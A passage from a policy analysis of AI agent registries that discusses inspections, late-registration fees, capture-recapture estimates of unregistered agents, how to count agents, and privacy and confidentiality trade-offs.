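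The inspectors would also need to arrive without warning. Staff at Dugway cut back their work before inspections, and an operator could delete an agent in seconds. Logs from a model company or cloud host would help, because the operator can't erase them. Random checks find few of the worst offenders, as happened in Gujarat, so a regulator would also need some targeted inspections.

### Leniency for late registration

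A grace period could encourage operators to register agents they had forgotten or had not known they should report. It works best with the other checks. For example, if a model company reports an account that is not in the register, the registry could write to the customer and offer a small late fee instead of the full fine. DHS wrote to chemical sites and found more than 1,000 that had to file.

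The late fee can't be too low, or operators will wait for the letter. Suppose registering costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, and an operator who gets caught must then register and pay the late fee. Waiting costs the operator:

chance of a letter × ($20,000 + late fee)

If the registry has an 80% chance of catching an unregistered agent, a late fee of $5,000 makes waiting as expensive as registering now. At 50% the fee must be $20,000, and at 5% it must be $380,000. A registry can therefore keep late fees low only if its matching is good at finding unregistered agents.

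Leniency could also make companies more willing to search their networks for unregistered agents, if the regulator agreed not to fine them for any they found and registered promptly. It would do little to persuade criminals to register theirs.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

A second list can also show roughly how many agents are missing from both lists. Biologists count fish the same way. They tag some, release them, and see what share of a later catch has tags.

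Suppose operators have registered 800 agents. An independent list, perhaps from model companies, has 300 agents, and 120 of them are also on the register. The register therefore includes 120 of 300, or 40%, of the agents on the independent list. If it includes the same share of all agents, the 800 registered agents are 40% of the total:

800 × 300 / 120 = 2,000

| | On the independent list | Not on it | Total |
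|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Not on the register | 180 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Nobody has seen the 1,020 agents on neither list. With a list of 300, chance alone could put the register's true coverage between about 34% and 46%, or a total of about 1,760 to 2,320 agents.

The method assumes that agents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the other. In practice, large companies are likely to register their agents and also to buy from suppliers that keep good records. Suppose 2,000 agents exist, half run by large companies and half by small operators:

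| | Large companies | Small operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| On the register | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| On the second list | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| On both | 189 | 3 | 192 |

The overlap is now 192 of 300, so the register appears to cover 64% of agents instead of 40%, and the estimated total falls to 1,250. An auditor could correct this by estimating each group separately, which gives 1,000 agents in each. But the estimate for small operators relies on only three matches. If chance had produced one match, it would be 3,000, and with six, 500.

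Matching errors usually have the opposite effect. If clerks failed to recognise 30 of the 120 shared agents, coverage would appear to be 30%, and the estimated total would rise to about 2,667. This is a serious risk, because nearly half of DHS's letters went to chemical sites that had already filed. The two lists must also describe the same day, since more than 40% of the MCP servers that Padilla found had stopped responding three days later.

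Agents that run privately on downloadable models can be missing from both lists. Suppose another 1,000 agents, all unregistered, run on their owners' hardware. They contact no model company, rent no machine and may never visit a website that checks signatures. The two lists and their overlap would not change, so the estimate would still be 2,000 agents when 3,000 exist, and true coverage would be 27%. More supplier lists would not help, because these agents have no supplier. The coverage figure should therefore be described as applying only to agents that use outside services.

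### What counts as one agent

Two lists of agents can't match unless they count the same thing. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports from an IETF meeting in San Francisco that technical identifiers often fail to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. An agent can create subagents to do parts of its task. Hadfield and colleagues write that agents can also split, copy themselves or merge, and that an ID system should work for agents that last "20 milliseconds or 20 years".

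Suppose a company's customer service agent starts a new copy for each of 5,000 calls a day, and each copy lasts 40 seconds. The company could count one agent, 5,000 a day, or the two or three running at an average moment. If each copy also starts two subagents, the daily count is 15,000. Suppose a second company runs a single agent all day, and only the first company registers its agents. The register then covers 50% of agents if each company counts as having one, but 99.98% if each copy counts as an agent.

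A register could count deployments instead of individual agents, where a deployment is one operator using one set of permissions for one purpose. Each entry would cover all copies of an agent and list how many there are. A copy or subagent with wider permissions would need its own entry. Otherwise, an operator could pass off a dangerous agent as a copy of a harmless one. Under this rule, the swarm of more than 1,200 agents that attacked Hugging Face might have been a single entry.

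It is also unclear how much an agent must change to count as a different one. Pautsch and colleagues point out that agents with the same stated abilities can behave differently because their models or circumstances have changed. Meunier and Major's draft lets operators decide, and they should use separate keys for any agents they want to tell apart. For a legal register, the regulator would need to decide, because operators who choose what counts as one agent can also choose their own coverage.

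### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The main cost objection is that registration and checks would burden many people whose agents do little. Hadfield and colleagues would therefore vary the requirements by risk, just as people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A minimum threshold would exempt a person whose agent sorts email, although operators might stay below it by understating what their agents can do. Matching would also cost less than inspections because suppliers already have most of the records, but the registry would still need staff to follow up on mismatches.

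Privacy is a harder problem. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests can reveal more than web browsing does, because they can include the user's goals and limits. Someone might ask an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and lets them attend a job interview without their employer knowing. If every agent had one permanent identifier, companies could combine records from many websites and learn a great deal about each agent's user. The risk is greatest for individuals with only one agent, because its identifier effectively identifies them.

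Some proposals would limit how much data is revealed. Hadfield and colleagues propose keeping sensitive data with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process. Flanagan notes that an agent can sometimes prove it has permission to do something without revealing who gave the permission. Matching a register against model companies' records needs only names and account numbers, so the companies would not have to hand over what an agent wrote. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes furthest, describing a draft system that lets websites separate wanted from unwanted bots without linking a request to a particular sender. This protects users, but it also prevents websites' logs from being used to check a register.

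Companies also worry that a list of their agents and tools could show competitors what they are working on and show attackers where to look. Model companies may not want to disclose their customers. A register could have a public part with basic details and a confidential part for the regulator, as the EU's database of high-risk AI systems does for policing and migration. But outsiders can't check the confidential part, and the US Department of Homeland Security has withheld AI uses from its public list without formal justification. An independent auditor with access to both parts could check whether the regulator had good reasons for what it kept secret.
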